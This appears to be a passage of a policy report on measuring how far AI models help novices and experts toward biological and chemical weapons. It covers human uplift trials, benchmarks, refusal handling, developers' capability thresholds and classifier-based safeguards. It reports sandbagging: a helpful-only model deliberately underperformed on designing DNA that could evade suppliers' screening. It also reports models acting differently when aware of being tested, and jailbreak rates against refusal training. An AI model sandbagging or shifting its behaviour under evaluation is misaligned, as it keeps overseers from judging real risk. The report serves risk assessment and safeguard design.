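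Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. They also found that the 2025 models did much worse on badly written questions, which novices tend to ask. They expect that trials with newer models could find more uplift. Only another trial could show whether novices would follow the better advice correctly.

### Larger gains on written and computer tasks

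*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect with models of about the same age. Its 57 novices worked on eight sets of in silico (computer-based) biology tasks, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Ten had no science background and answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had a technical background and could program. Most of them did one coding or design task, either with AI or without it.

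Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio, which compares $p/(1-p)$ in the two groups rather than $p$. An accuracy of 5% corresponds to odds of 0.053, and multiplying these by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of about 18%. The uplift ratio $p_1/p_0$ is therefore about 3.5, which is still large.

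On one test of practical virology, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts who had the internet but no AI scored 22.2%. This result does not show that the novices had acquired an expert's ability, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and might have done better with more time. On a test of molecular biology, the experts scored 32.5% and the novices with AI scored 25.3%.

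The best models working alone usually did better than the novices who used them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2%, almost twice the score of novices with AI. Some novices evidently had access to a good answer and did not use it. If people become better at working with models, measured uplift could rise even with the same models.

AI gave no advantage on one long virology design task, where people scored 53.4% with it and 58.2% without. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, which they suspect removed the need to search for it, something AI does well. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions for the human participants, so this result is hard to interpret.

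The written part of the study depends heavily on ten people, and some of the participants had experience testing language models, so a couple of unusually skilled users could strongly affect the scores. Even so, the difference appeared on seven of the eight sets of tasks, and the lower end of the interval is well above 1.

### Anthropic's planning trials and the first studies

Anthropic has run several trials in which people plan a biological attack on paper. It reports them in its system cards, which are documents developers publish about a model's abilities and safety tests. In the trial reported in the Claude Opus 4 card of May 2025, participants had up to two days to write a plan. Graders gave those who used the model an average score of 63%, about 2.5 times the 25% average for those who had only the internet. Anthropic released the model with stricter safeguards partly because of this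 result. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier trials of this kind were extremely small, with as few as 8 to 10 participants.

Anthropic later ran trials with trained scientists. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, reports that biologists with doctorates scored 1.97 times as high on a virology planning task with the model as without it. In the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with AI averaged 0.64 out of 1, and those with only the internet averaged 0.37, a ratio of about 1.7. The graders judged none of the plans fully workable.

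The fall in the ratios from 2.5 to 1.7 does not mean that newer models help less, because the tasks differed and scientists start from a higher baseline than novices, which leaves less room for a large ratio. Researchers can only measure a trend over time if they use the same task and recruit similar people for each trial.

The studies from early 2024 are now mostly of historical interest. RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* compared attack plans by 36 people with different levels of experience and found that access to AI made no significant difference. One of the two models slightly raised the scores and the other slightly lowered them. Participants used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused their requests. In *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50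 students, and let the experts use a version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions. AI raised accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither increase was significant.

People often cited these early results as reassurance, but they are weak evidence about models released two years later. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), the pilot study that distinguishes describing a procedure from carrying it out, tested ten novices at the bench. Those with AI did slightly better, but ten people are far too few to show whether the advantage was real.

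### Why laboratory work shows less uplift

On a written task, a participant can copy what the model suggests. Zhang and colleagues found that answers from people with AI were about 38 words longer on average, and concluded that these answers often contained text written by the model. The score then partly measures the model's knowledge, whether or not the participant understood the answer. In a laboratory, the participant has to turn the same advice into a series of physical actions and get each one right.

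A model also has to rely on what the user tells it. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) describes ordinary lab work as full of failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. An experienced scientist might notice that a sample looks slightly wrong and tell the model, but a novice may not know that this matters, leaving the model to advise on the wrong problem. This may also be why participants found videos so useful, since a video can show what a step should look like.

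Scoring accounts for some of the gap as well. Graders of written plans usually give partial credit, while the main measure in the laboratory trial required success at every core task. Suppose that a plan has ten essential parts, and that the author has a 63% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. The average score will be 63%, but the chance that the whole plan works is

$$0.63^{10} \approx 0.01$$

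or about 1%. AI could greatly improve the average score and still leave almost every plan with a fatal mistake. This is an invented case, but it shows how Anthropic's graders could find large gains without finding a workable plan.

A high baseline also limits the ratio on some tasks. Since 55.3% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, even perfect success in the AI group would have given a ratio of only 1.8. On the written tasks, where people without AI were right about 5% of the time, the ratio could have reached 20. This limit does not explain the result for the core sequence, where the baseline was also low.

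Which kind of trial is more relevant depends on the attacker. Laboratory trials are a better guide for novices, because physical work is likely to be a serious obstacle for them. Trained scientists may already have the practical skills, so better planning could more directly improve their chances of success. None of the laboratory trials described here recruited experienced scientists, although AI may increase the danger from this group the most.

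### The evidence on chemical weapons

Almost all of these trials concern biology. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (July 2026) describes the main human study that covers chemical weapons. The study compared using an unreleased frontier model with using the ordinary internet. Of the more than 7,000 people invited, over 2,000 registered, and the study ended up with 527 usable "red teams", which play the part of attackers.

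Dividing the study's 527 teams among the four CBRN fields and three groups leaves an average of about 44 teams per group in each field. If about half of the teams succeeded, a comparison between two such groups would have a margin of error of roughly 21 percentage points. The study could therefore detect a large chemical uplift but could easily miss a moderate one. Combining the four fields would give a more precise average but might hide a difference between chemistry and the others.

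There appears to be no public laboratory trial of chemical uplift comparable to Active Site's. The biological results are a poor guide to chemical uplift, because chemical work requires different skills and novices may have a different success rate without AI. Brent and McKelvey describe a Norwegian extremist who managed complex chemical work for an explosive, apparently without AI. One case cannot establish a success rate, and an explosive is not a chemical weapon. But if untrained people are more likely to succeed at chemistry than at virology, a model with a small uplift ratio could still add many successes.

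Researchers could run a chemical trial by asking novices to make a harmless compound that requires similar skills. Until they do, a legislature that includes chemical weapons in a carve-out will have to rely more on the possible harm and on tests of what models know. That is a weaker basis than it has for biology, but the lack of trial evidence is not a reason to assume that chemical uplift is low.

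### Using 2025 results in late 2026

The models in Active Site's trial were already old when Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and received GPT-5 only about six weeks into the eight-week trial. By November, OpenAI was comparing GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on laboratory tasks. No laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models seems to have been published yet. The CBRN study is more recent, but because it had hundreds of teams in four weapons fields, it presumably tested knowledge or planning rather than physical work.

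Some parts of the 2025 trial will go out of date slowly. The internet group's results are still a useful estimate of what novices can do without AI, and the laboratory work has not become easier. The AI group's results are much less useful now, because they depended on advice that newer models might not give. The upper limit of 2.6 on the uplift for a typical task applies only to the models and people in the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

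Officials should therefore expect current models to help novices more than the 2025 models did, though how much more is unknown. They should not assume that the large gains on written tasks will carry over to the laboratory. The 2025 trial does not prove that current models are safe, because it tested earlier models and could not rule out a doubling even for those.

It is also unclear how much uplift in a trial would change the risk of an actual attack. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it fits the idea that attackers face many obstacles that such a trial leaves out.

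The obvious remedy is to repeat the trial with current models, but time is a bigger obstacle than money. The trial took four people over a year, longer than the gap between many model releases. METR notes that its $1.9 million cost was comparable to that of leading biology benchmarks, one of which cost $2.9 million. METR thinks researchers can now work faster without losing rigour, and suggests that AI companies pool their money or that government AI safety institutes run the trials.

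Repeating the full trial might still take too long for any particular release. Researchers could keep a laboratory and a pool of volunteers ready, and test each major new model on one or two tasks, such as assembling DNA, where the 2025 models gave a lot of bad advice. They would need a new internet group each time, because later volunteers might be more skilled than those in 2025. These shorter trials could show within weeks whether better advice was starting to produce better laboratory work, though they would not measure the whole path to a weapon.

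## Testing models and deciding when a threshold is crossed

Human trials are too slow for most decisions about new models. Active Site started its trial in June 2025 and published the results eight months later, in February 2026. Anthropic alone released at least five major models between June and November 2026. Developers therefore rely mostly on quicker tests, in which a model answers questions, works through a long task or advises an expert playing an attacker. The results help developers decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which they require stronger safeguards.

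A model that passes a test has the ability being tested, but a model that fails may also have it if the testers did not bring out its full ability. Elicitation is the effort to bring out the most a model can do, and when it is weak, the model looks safer than it is.

### Question sets

One widely used question set is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio introduced in 2025. It asks about practical problems in virology, such as why an experiment failed, and many questions include an image. According to SecureBio's April 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the test has 322 questions on methods with dual-use potential and excludes overtly hazardous material. A model with a high score can give good advice on difficult laboratory work, but the score doesn't measure whether a user could carry out that advice.

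Experts averaged only 22.1%, partly because the scoring is strict. Each question lists several statements, and the person or model has to pick every correct one and no others. Suppose that a question has five statements and that an expert judges each one correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of getting the whole question right is then

$$0.74^5 \approx 0.22$$

A model that judged each statement correctly 89% of the time would score $0.89^5 \approx 0.56$. In this simplified case, a model can score two and a half times as high as the experts by making slightly fewer than half as many mistakes.

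The best models now score about 50%. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% before its release, higher than any of the experts who took the test, although many experts answered only some of the questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reports scores of 56% for that model, 57% for the older Mythos Preview and 47% for Claude Opus 4.8. With 322 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about five points either way, so these scores don't reliably show which of the top models is best.

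A test saturates when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. Models can still improve on the VCT, but comparing them with experts is no longer informative. Anthropic counts a VCT score as notable if it reaches the experts' 22.1%, and all of these models easily passed that. The next model will presumably pass it too, whether or not it is more dangerous.

Scores under the same test name may also come from different questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 279-question version of the VCT and leaves out the 172 questions that require images. Experts scored 21.1% on the remaining 107. A text-only score doesn't measure how well a model would interpret a photograph of a failed experiment, which a novice might need help with.

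If questions leak into a model's training data, the score partly measures memory. Testers can avoid this by using unpublished material. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes an OpenAI test built on 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly. The model estimates how likely each experiment is to support a hypothesis. Web access can also distort comparisons between models. OpenAI lowered GPT-6 Astra's score on World Class Bio, a SecureBio test of rare expert knowledge, from 61.6% to 59.2% because Astra could search the web and the models it was compared with could not.

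### Refusals that look like inability

A model may be able to answer questions that it refuses. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that it has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra and no extra training, but a different limit on what it will answer. On a test of biological risk knowledge, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions and scored 78.3%, while Astra refused 29.2% and scored 63.3%. Most of that 15-point gap must come from the difference in refusals. An official who saw only Astra's score would have underestimated what someone could obtain by getting round its refusals.

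Testers can treat refusals in three ways. Suppose that a model faces $n = 100$ questions, refuses $r = 35$ of them and answers $c = 47$ correctly:

$$\frac{c}{n} = 47\% \qquad\quad \frac{c}{n-r} = \frac{47}{65} \approx 72\% \qquad\quad \frac{c+r}{n} = 82\%$$

The lowest figure counts every refusal as a wrong answer. The middle figure leaves out refused questions, as SecureBio's corrected scores do. OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct, to estimate what capability safety training might be hiding. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85.0% by that method, above the 80% that OpenAI takes as a sign of High capability, its lower threshold. Without the adjustment, it would have scored just under 80%.

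Excluding refusals from a model's score works well when there are few of them. But Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of SecureBio's questions about human pathogens, so its corrected score depends on the few it answered, which may have been the least sensitive. SecureBio also found that GPT-5.5 sometimes announced a refusal and then gave much of the answer, so a tester who read only the opening words would have recorded a safe response.

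A model's refusals can also change after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) found that the share of harmless biology prompts one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57% in early November. An outsider who repeats a test a month later might get a different result from a model with the same name.

The best remedy is to test a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained not to refuse requests. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5 for its automated tests on known biological weapons and its expert red-teaming. Outsiders who have only the public product can't test this version.

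### Long written tasks

A weapons project involves many connected decisions, and a short question covers only one of them. Anthropic therefore tests whether a model can work through a complex process from beginning to end, using two long virology tasks it developed with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science. A rubric gives credit for each part, and Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable.

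Mythos 5 scored 0.91 on one task and 0.77 on the other, below Mythos Preview's 0.81 on that second task. Anthropic attributes the lower score to shorter answers that skipped small steps the rubric rewards, not to a loss of ability. This explanation is easier to accept because Anthropic didn't use the result to relax any safeguard. But if short answers can put a capable model below the mark, a weaker model could presumably pass by writing more. As with the planning trials, a high average can also hide a single mistake that would ruin the plan.

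Experts can judge more open-ended work, where no rubric lists every good answer, but even they can only say whether a design looks right. Anthropic acknowledges that it could not test the biological designs from Mythos 5 in a laboratory, so it does not know whether they would work.

### Agent tasks

In agent tasks, a model uses software tools to finish a piece of work. One of SecureBio's sets includes writing a program to control a laboratory robot, and another has nine tasks that use biological design tools. GPT-5.5 did better than the median expert on the first set, but it sometimes lost marks for trivial coding errors such as wrong indentation. A person working with the model could fix these in seconds, so the score probably understates what they could do together. On the second set, GPT-5.5 refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little.

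Anthropic and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics used a harder design task, based on unpublished RNA sequences. The model receives measurements for some sequences but isn't told what they mean. It has to predict the values for other sequences and design new ones that score as high as possible. Dyno had already given the task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. On prediction, Mythos 5's average was better than 90% of those people. On design, its average was above the 75th percentile, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human.

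For an attacker, the best attempt may matter more than the average. If a model beats the best human once in every eight attempts, the chance that it does so at least once in 20 attempts is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{20} \approx 93\%$$

But the attacker would still have to work out which of the 20 designs was the good one, which usually takes laboratory work.

The time and tokens that testers allow also affect the result. Each model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, while the humans had two to three hours. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, estimates that the humans effectively had two to ten times the resources, since a million tokens cost about $50 and a scientist in this field earns $150 to $250 an hour. A state or a wealthy group would also run a model for longer than two hours. Mythos 5 and two other models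 improved on nearly every measure when Anthropic gave them the reports from eight earlier attempts and up to 24 hours of tool use.

### Expert red-teaming

In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and question a model for hours or days. They can follow up on vague answers and try different approaches, which lets them discover abilities that nobody thought to write a test question about. Three SecureBio scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours with pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. In one conversation, the model proposed a series of experiments that largely matched an unpublished study. This match is better evidence of scientific reasoning than a good score on questions that might have leaked.

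However, two of the experts could not find the limits of the model's knowledge because it refused so much in their fields. SecureBio also had access to the models for only a week. Red-teaming results depend heavily on who does the testing, because a specialist with little experience of language models may miss abilities that a more practised user would find. Anthropic says that getting the best scientific work out of its models takes expertise in both the science and the models, and often several rounds. Since a typical attacker would have less expertise in both, a red team could also overstate the danger from unskilled users.

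Human evaluations often involve very few experts. The LessWrong review found that Anthropic's judgement on Mythos 5.1, a September 2026 update of Mythos 5, depended mostly on human evaluations that may have involved fewer than ten experts. If two of them had been unusually impressed or unimpressed, the overall result could have been quite different.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested might deliberately do badly on a dangerous task, which researchers call sandbagging. To look for this, Anthropic had Mythos Preview score 2,440 records of tests on Mythos 5 or its helpful-only version, 1,700 of them from biological tests, for signs of refusal or deliberate underperformance. Researchers then read the nine records it flagged. In two, the helpful-only version had decided not to try its hardest at designing DNA that could get past suppliers' checks. In six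 others, it considered refusing but went ahead. Anthropic found no worrying case in the final model and thinks the tendency is unlikely to have affected its conclusions.

This is moderately reassuring, but the check relied on one Claude model to notice subtle behaviour in another. It also mostly covered cases where the model's written reasoning revealed the behaviour. Anthropic has ways of examining a model's internal activity for signs that it is aware of being tested but doesn't say so, but these measures agreed only weakly with one another.

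Awareness can also push a score up. In one record, the helpful-only version justified giving a useful answer partly by noting that it was probably in an evaluation. It might have been less willing to answer the same request in real use. The problem isn't limited to Anthropic's models. thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google's new model is much more aware of tests than its predecessors, and that the evidence on how much this matters is mixed.

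### From scores to risk

Even a perfect measurement of a model's ability would not measure risk. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) is mainly about how far test scores are from an estimate of real-world risk and what work remains to connect them. The preprint, which has not yet been peer reviewed, brings together hundreds of papers on benchmarks, human trials, synthesis screening and company policies. Turner is a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence.

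A VCT score measures only the advice a person could get at a few of the laboratory stages, and nobody has a good estimate of how many people would attempt an attack. Doubling a model's VCT score might therefore double the risk or barely change it.

Turner also ran into the safeguards himself when he tried to use AI agents to check the facts in his manuscript. Nearly every model he tried refused at some point because of the subject, so he finished the checking by hand.

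### The gap in chemical testing

Chemical testing is much less extensive than biological testing. All of the automated weapons tests in the Mythos 5 system card are biological. Its chemical evidence comes entirely from expert red-teamers and a trial in which seven chemists with doctorates had the model and three had only the internet. For Mythos 5.1, only three experts gave feedback on chemical uplift. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight tests under "Biological and Chemical", but all eight appear from their titles to be about biology. The card also includes a medicinal chemistry test, but as a measure of the model's benefits.

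The limited evidence on chemical risk is not reassuring. The chemical red-teamers rated the uplift from Mythos 5 at or near specialist level, higher than the biology red-teamers typically did. They also found frequent arithmetic mistakes, and plans that would still need trained chemists to carry out. There were so few red-teamers that the difference between the two fields could easily be due to chance or to one group grading more strictly. But a regulator who looked only at benchmark scores would see many results for biology and none for chemistry, and might mistake the missing results for low risk.

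An automated chemical test need not be dangerous. Developers could model it on the VCT, asking about practical problems in ordinary chemical work and leaving out the most sensitive material.

### What the companies' thresholds mean

Each of the three largest US developers defines dangerous ability in its own words. Anthropic's definitions come from its system card for Mythos 5. Fortune (2025) summarises OpenAI's lower threshold, and the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the higher one. Google DeepMind's wording comes from the September 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework.

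| Developer | Help with known weapons | Help with new weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: the model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophe | CB-2: the model can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon |
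| OpenAI | High: the model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Critical: the model can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the engineering of a biological threat with tools and no human involvement |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN uplift level 1: the model gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift, in scenarios the company has worked out, to add expected harm on a severe scale | No separate level |

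The same model could cross the threshold under one set of definitions but not another. For example, a model that helped science graduates but not complete novices might cross CB-1 and stay below High. Google's threshold depends on expected harm, so the company has to estimate both what the model can do and how many people would misuse it. None of the three definitions specifies how large an effect must be to count as "significant" or "meaningful", and the European code has the same problem in law.

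A developer can also rewrite its thresholds. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, describes the earlier CB-2 threshold as covering a model that could "significantly help" teams, for example moderately resourced ones with expert backing, to make and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. By June the test was whether the model could stand in for a world-leading specialist. Dropping the comparison with COVID-19 makes the threshold easier to cross, but requiring the model to substitute for an expert, rather than help one, makes it harder. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists the updated threshold among its changes. A company with good reasons for such a change can publish them, but no outside body has to approve the change.

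### Showing danger and ruling it out

Suppose a developer sets its threshold at an uplift ratio of $\tau$, and its tests give a range of plausible values from $L$ to $H$. The tests show that the model is dangerous if $L > \tau$, rule out the danger if $H < \tau$, and are inconclusive if $\tau$ lies between $L$ and $H$. Active Site's trial would be inconclusive at a threshold of 2, because its range for the core laboratory sequence was 0.24 to 2.62.

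Most real decisions fall into this middle area, so the result depends on whether danger has to be shown or ruled out. If the developer adds safeguards only after someone has shown danger, weak or hurried tests make release without them more likely. If it has to rule out danger first, weak tests lead to more protection, which gives the developer a reason to pay for better ones.

Developers have mostly been cautious about known weapons. Adding a classifier to a harmless model means some scientists get unhelpful answers until the developer removes it, while leaving one off a dangerous model may cause permanent harm. Stricter safeguards have greater drawbacks, so a company may be less willing to assume the worst when that would mean keeping a model off the market.

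In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold it used at the time, and released the model with the stricter safeguards it calls ASL-3, according to a summary of the model's *System card*. Since February 2026, its policy has focused less on ruling thresholds in or out and more on the overall level of risk, according to *Section 2*, another summary of the Mythos Preview card. This allows more nuance but gives outsiders less to hold the company to.

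### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run programs and carry out tasks for a user. It was the company's first product classified as High for biology and chemistry. The *ChatGPT agent system card* states that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that the company chose this classification as a precaution. OpenAI then activated the safeguards that its framework requires for High models.

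Test scores alone can't explain why OpenAI classified ChatGPT Agent as High. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an outside analysis, found that the agent performed much like o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on the dangerous-capability tests. OpenAI had not classified o3 as High. Either the agent's tools added something that the tests did not measure, or OpenAI had become more cautious about the same level of ability. The analysis also points out that, as a result of the decision, OpenAI's case for safety depended on its safeguards rather than on its earlier claim that its models lacked dangerous abilities.

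An outsider could read about the tests and the external red-teaming in the system card, but could not repeat the tests with the refusals switched off. This matters less than it would if the company had decided that the model was below the threshold. Nobody needs to verify a danger that the company already assumes, and it is more useful to check whether its safeguards work. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, praised the precaution and the external testing. OpenAI repeated almost the same wording when it classified GPT-5 as High soon afterwards.

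### Claude Mythos 5, June 2026

Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 abilities without claiming to have proved this, and said that only compelling evidence would have changed its decision. The CB-2 decision was harder. Anthropic concluded that the model did not reach that threshold, but that this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers and would probably improve an expert team's chances of developing a new biological weapon.

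These statements are consistent, because a tool can be very useful to a team of experts without replacing any of them. But under the earlier wording of CB-2, significant help might have been enough to cross the threshold, at least if the resulting weapon could do far more damage than COVID-19.

The strongest evidence that the threshold had been crossed came from an exercise on a crop disease. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with a specialist in language models for 16 hours to design a way of protecting the crop. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Independent experts graded the plans, and two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist scored higher than all three teams that had one. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

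With only six teams, non-specialist teams would take the top two places one time in five if the ranking were pure luck. The exercise also had no teams working without the model, so it can't show that Mythos 5 removed an advantage the specialists would otherwise have had. That is still a reasonable guess, because two of the specialists were leading experts on the disease.

Other evidence supported the same conclusion. Several red-teamers said the model did work they would normally have taken to a consultant. In another test, it was better than the other Claude models at predicting whether altered versions of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble properly, even when Anthropic gave it training data that misled several of them.

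However, Anthropic also reported two weaknesses. The model recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced ideas that reviewers found really new, and it had poor strategic judgement. It accepted plans in which it had identified mistakes, and it underestimated how errors add up over a long project. In a separate trial, five teams planned a catastrophic biological scenario with the model's help, and every plan had critical gaps.

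Both weaknesses are relevant to whether a model can replace a leading expert, but they are less reassuring if the team already includes one, since a good scientist could supply the judgement and use the model for everything else. Anthropic seems to have accepted this. Although it placed the model below CB-2, it added new classifiers to the public version, Fable 5, to restrict advanced biological research, and reserved the unrestricted version for vetted users. It also warned that a determined and sophisticated state would have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's abilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights.

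An outsider could check only parts of this. The system card gives scores, numbers of participants and a frank list of reasons for and against the decision, and outside firms ran or graded some of the work. But the conversations, plans and full ratings are not public, often for good reason. The card also doesn't state what result in the crop exercise would have crossed the threshold. Many readers of the full card would probably agree with the decision, but they couldn't establish that it was right.

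### Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 also concludes that the model has CB-1 abilities but not CB-2 abilities, mainly by comparing it with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests, and it had not improved on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

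Comparing a new model with an earlier one saves a lot of work and is sensible when the two are alike, but the conclusion is only as reliable as the one about the earlier model. The LessWrong review of Mythos 5.1 agreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the public evidence, but called it highly concerning that the company had disclosed no third-party assessment of chemical and biological risk. If Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos 5.1 was wrong, the one about Opus 5.5 probably is too.

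A series of modest differences can also add up to a large one. Suppose that each new model is 10% more capable than the last on some relevant scale. No single step looks important, yet after seven steps the total increase is

$$1.1^7 - 1 \approx 95\%$$

Anthropic could guard against this by comparing every model with a fixed reference as well as with its immediate predecessor.

*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) names two outside evaluators that tested the model before release, METR and Frontier Design, which had also run the crop exercise. This is more independent than a developer testing its own model, but it is different from checking the developer's conclusion. The LessWrong review suggests that an assessor should see all the non-public data behind a decision, ask follow-up questions and publish its own view. SecureBio has done this for one of Anthropic's risk reports, so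 the idea is practical.

### System cards since October

Developers have kept publishing new evidence, but the main classifications have not changed. After adjusting for refusals, OpenAI found that GPT-Rosalind-6 passed the indicative mark for High on three of four tests, and OpenAI kept the model at High. The November system card for GPT-6.2 adds tests of whether a model can invent methods in computational biology and whether it can run a simulated laboratory workflow on harmless organisms. OpenAI describes the first test as exploratory. These tests measure abilities closer to those in the higher thresholds than more virology questions would.

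Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon is 217 pages long and, according to thezvi, cannot rule out that the model has crossed several of the company's thresholds. He welcomed the length but complained that he often could not tell what a score meant. A long report helps outsiders only if it includes a comparison with humans, an explanation of how refusals were handled, and the result that would have caused concern.

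In November Anthropic again placed its newest model, Mythos 5.2, below CB-2. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with that decision.

In a new exercise described in the system card, expert graders estimated that the teams' reports would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Most participants said they could not have finished the task in 16 hours without the model.

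He objects that Anthropic does not say what higher number would have triggered the threshold, and he doubts that the method will catch a sudden jump in ability before it happens. A weapons carve-out could partly address this by requiring developers to write down, before testing begins, which results would count as crossing a threshold and which would rule it out, and to file that record with the regulator. Developers could still depart from it when the results were odd, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5's shorter answers, but they would have to explain why.

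## Blocking and monitoring dangerous requests

A developer that decides its model may have crossed a weapons threshold has to block dangerous requests without blocking ordinary science. It can do this most fully for a hosted model, which runs on computers the developer controls, because it can check every request and answer. Developers usually check in several steps, so someone who gets past one may still fail at the next.

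### From the request to the account

Developers first train the model to refuse requests for help with a weapon. This training needs no extra system and adds no delay, but it is weak against people who try to get around it. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a Claude model with no other protection refused only 14% of automated jailbreak attempts.

A classifier can also check the request before the main model answers. If it flags the request, the developer can refuse it or pass it to a weaker model. Anthropic passed flagged requests to a weaker model in its own apps for Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* explains that Claude Opus 4.8 answered these prompts, which never reached Fable 5. This hand-off still gives honest users an answer while limiting attackers to what the weaker model can offer. But the substitute also improves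 over time, and by August it was Opus 5. The hand-off therefore protects people only as long as the substitute is safe enough on its own.

Some requests look harmless until the model starts to answer, so developers add a classifier that checks the answer. Holding back the whole answer until the classifier has checked it is safest, but it makes the user wait. Anthropic's classifier instead scores the text as the model writes and can stop the answer partway, so a user may see the beginning before the block. Blocking also depends on the rest of the system working. In one of Sharma and colleagues' trials, a fault let participants receive up to 128 tokens, roughly 100 words, after the classifier had flagged the answer.

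Checks on single requests and answers can miss a dangerous project spread across many messages, so the next step is to review the whole conversation. For scientific agents, Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 2* recommends keeping records of the original goal, every tool use, any request for more access and any human approval. Reviewing the conversation can happen hours later, giving a slower model or a person time to do it well, but by then the user already has the answers.

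The last step is to act on the account. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how the company's investigators review suspicious activity, try to find out who is behind it, ban the accounts and use what they learn to improve the safeguards. Human judgement is most useful at this step because the evidence is often ambiguous and a ban harms an honest customer far more than a single refusal does. A developer may also tell the authorities, though the law determines whether it has to.

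### Where to draw the line in biology

Anthropic trains its classifiers from a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language that describes allowed and blocked content. A language model writes many examples of each kind, and the classifiers learn from them. For example, a set of rules for chemistry allows explanations of high-school chemistry and household chemicals but blocks help with producing restricted chemicals. To change how a topic is handled, the company can rewrite the rules and retrain the classifiers without retraining the main model.

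The hard part is deciding what the rules should be for research that could help either a doctor or an attacker. Let $p$ be the chance that a request is malicious, $H$ the harm that an answer would then add, and $c$ the cost of refusing an honest user. Blocking is worthwhile if

$$pH > (1-p)c \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad p > \frac{c}{H+c}$$

If $H$ is a million times $c$, the developer should block the request even when the chance of malice is only about one in a million. This is roughly how a company can justify blocking whole areas of biology.

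Critics can accept the formula but dispute the values used in it. One answer rarely determines whether an attack succeeds, and an attacker may get the same answer from another model, so $H$ could be much smaller than the harm of a pandemic. Refusals can also delay medical research, which raises $c$. Passing blocked requests to a weaker model still gives users some help, which lowers $c$ and makes a broad block easier to defend.

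On older models, Anthropic mainly blocked material that could help novices recreate known biological weapons. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology requests. In August it began to allow most everyday biology questions but continued to block dual-use topics, including virology, toxicology and molecular design.

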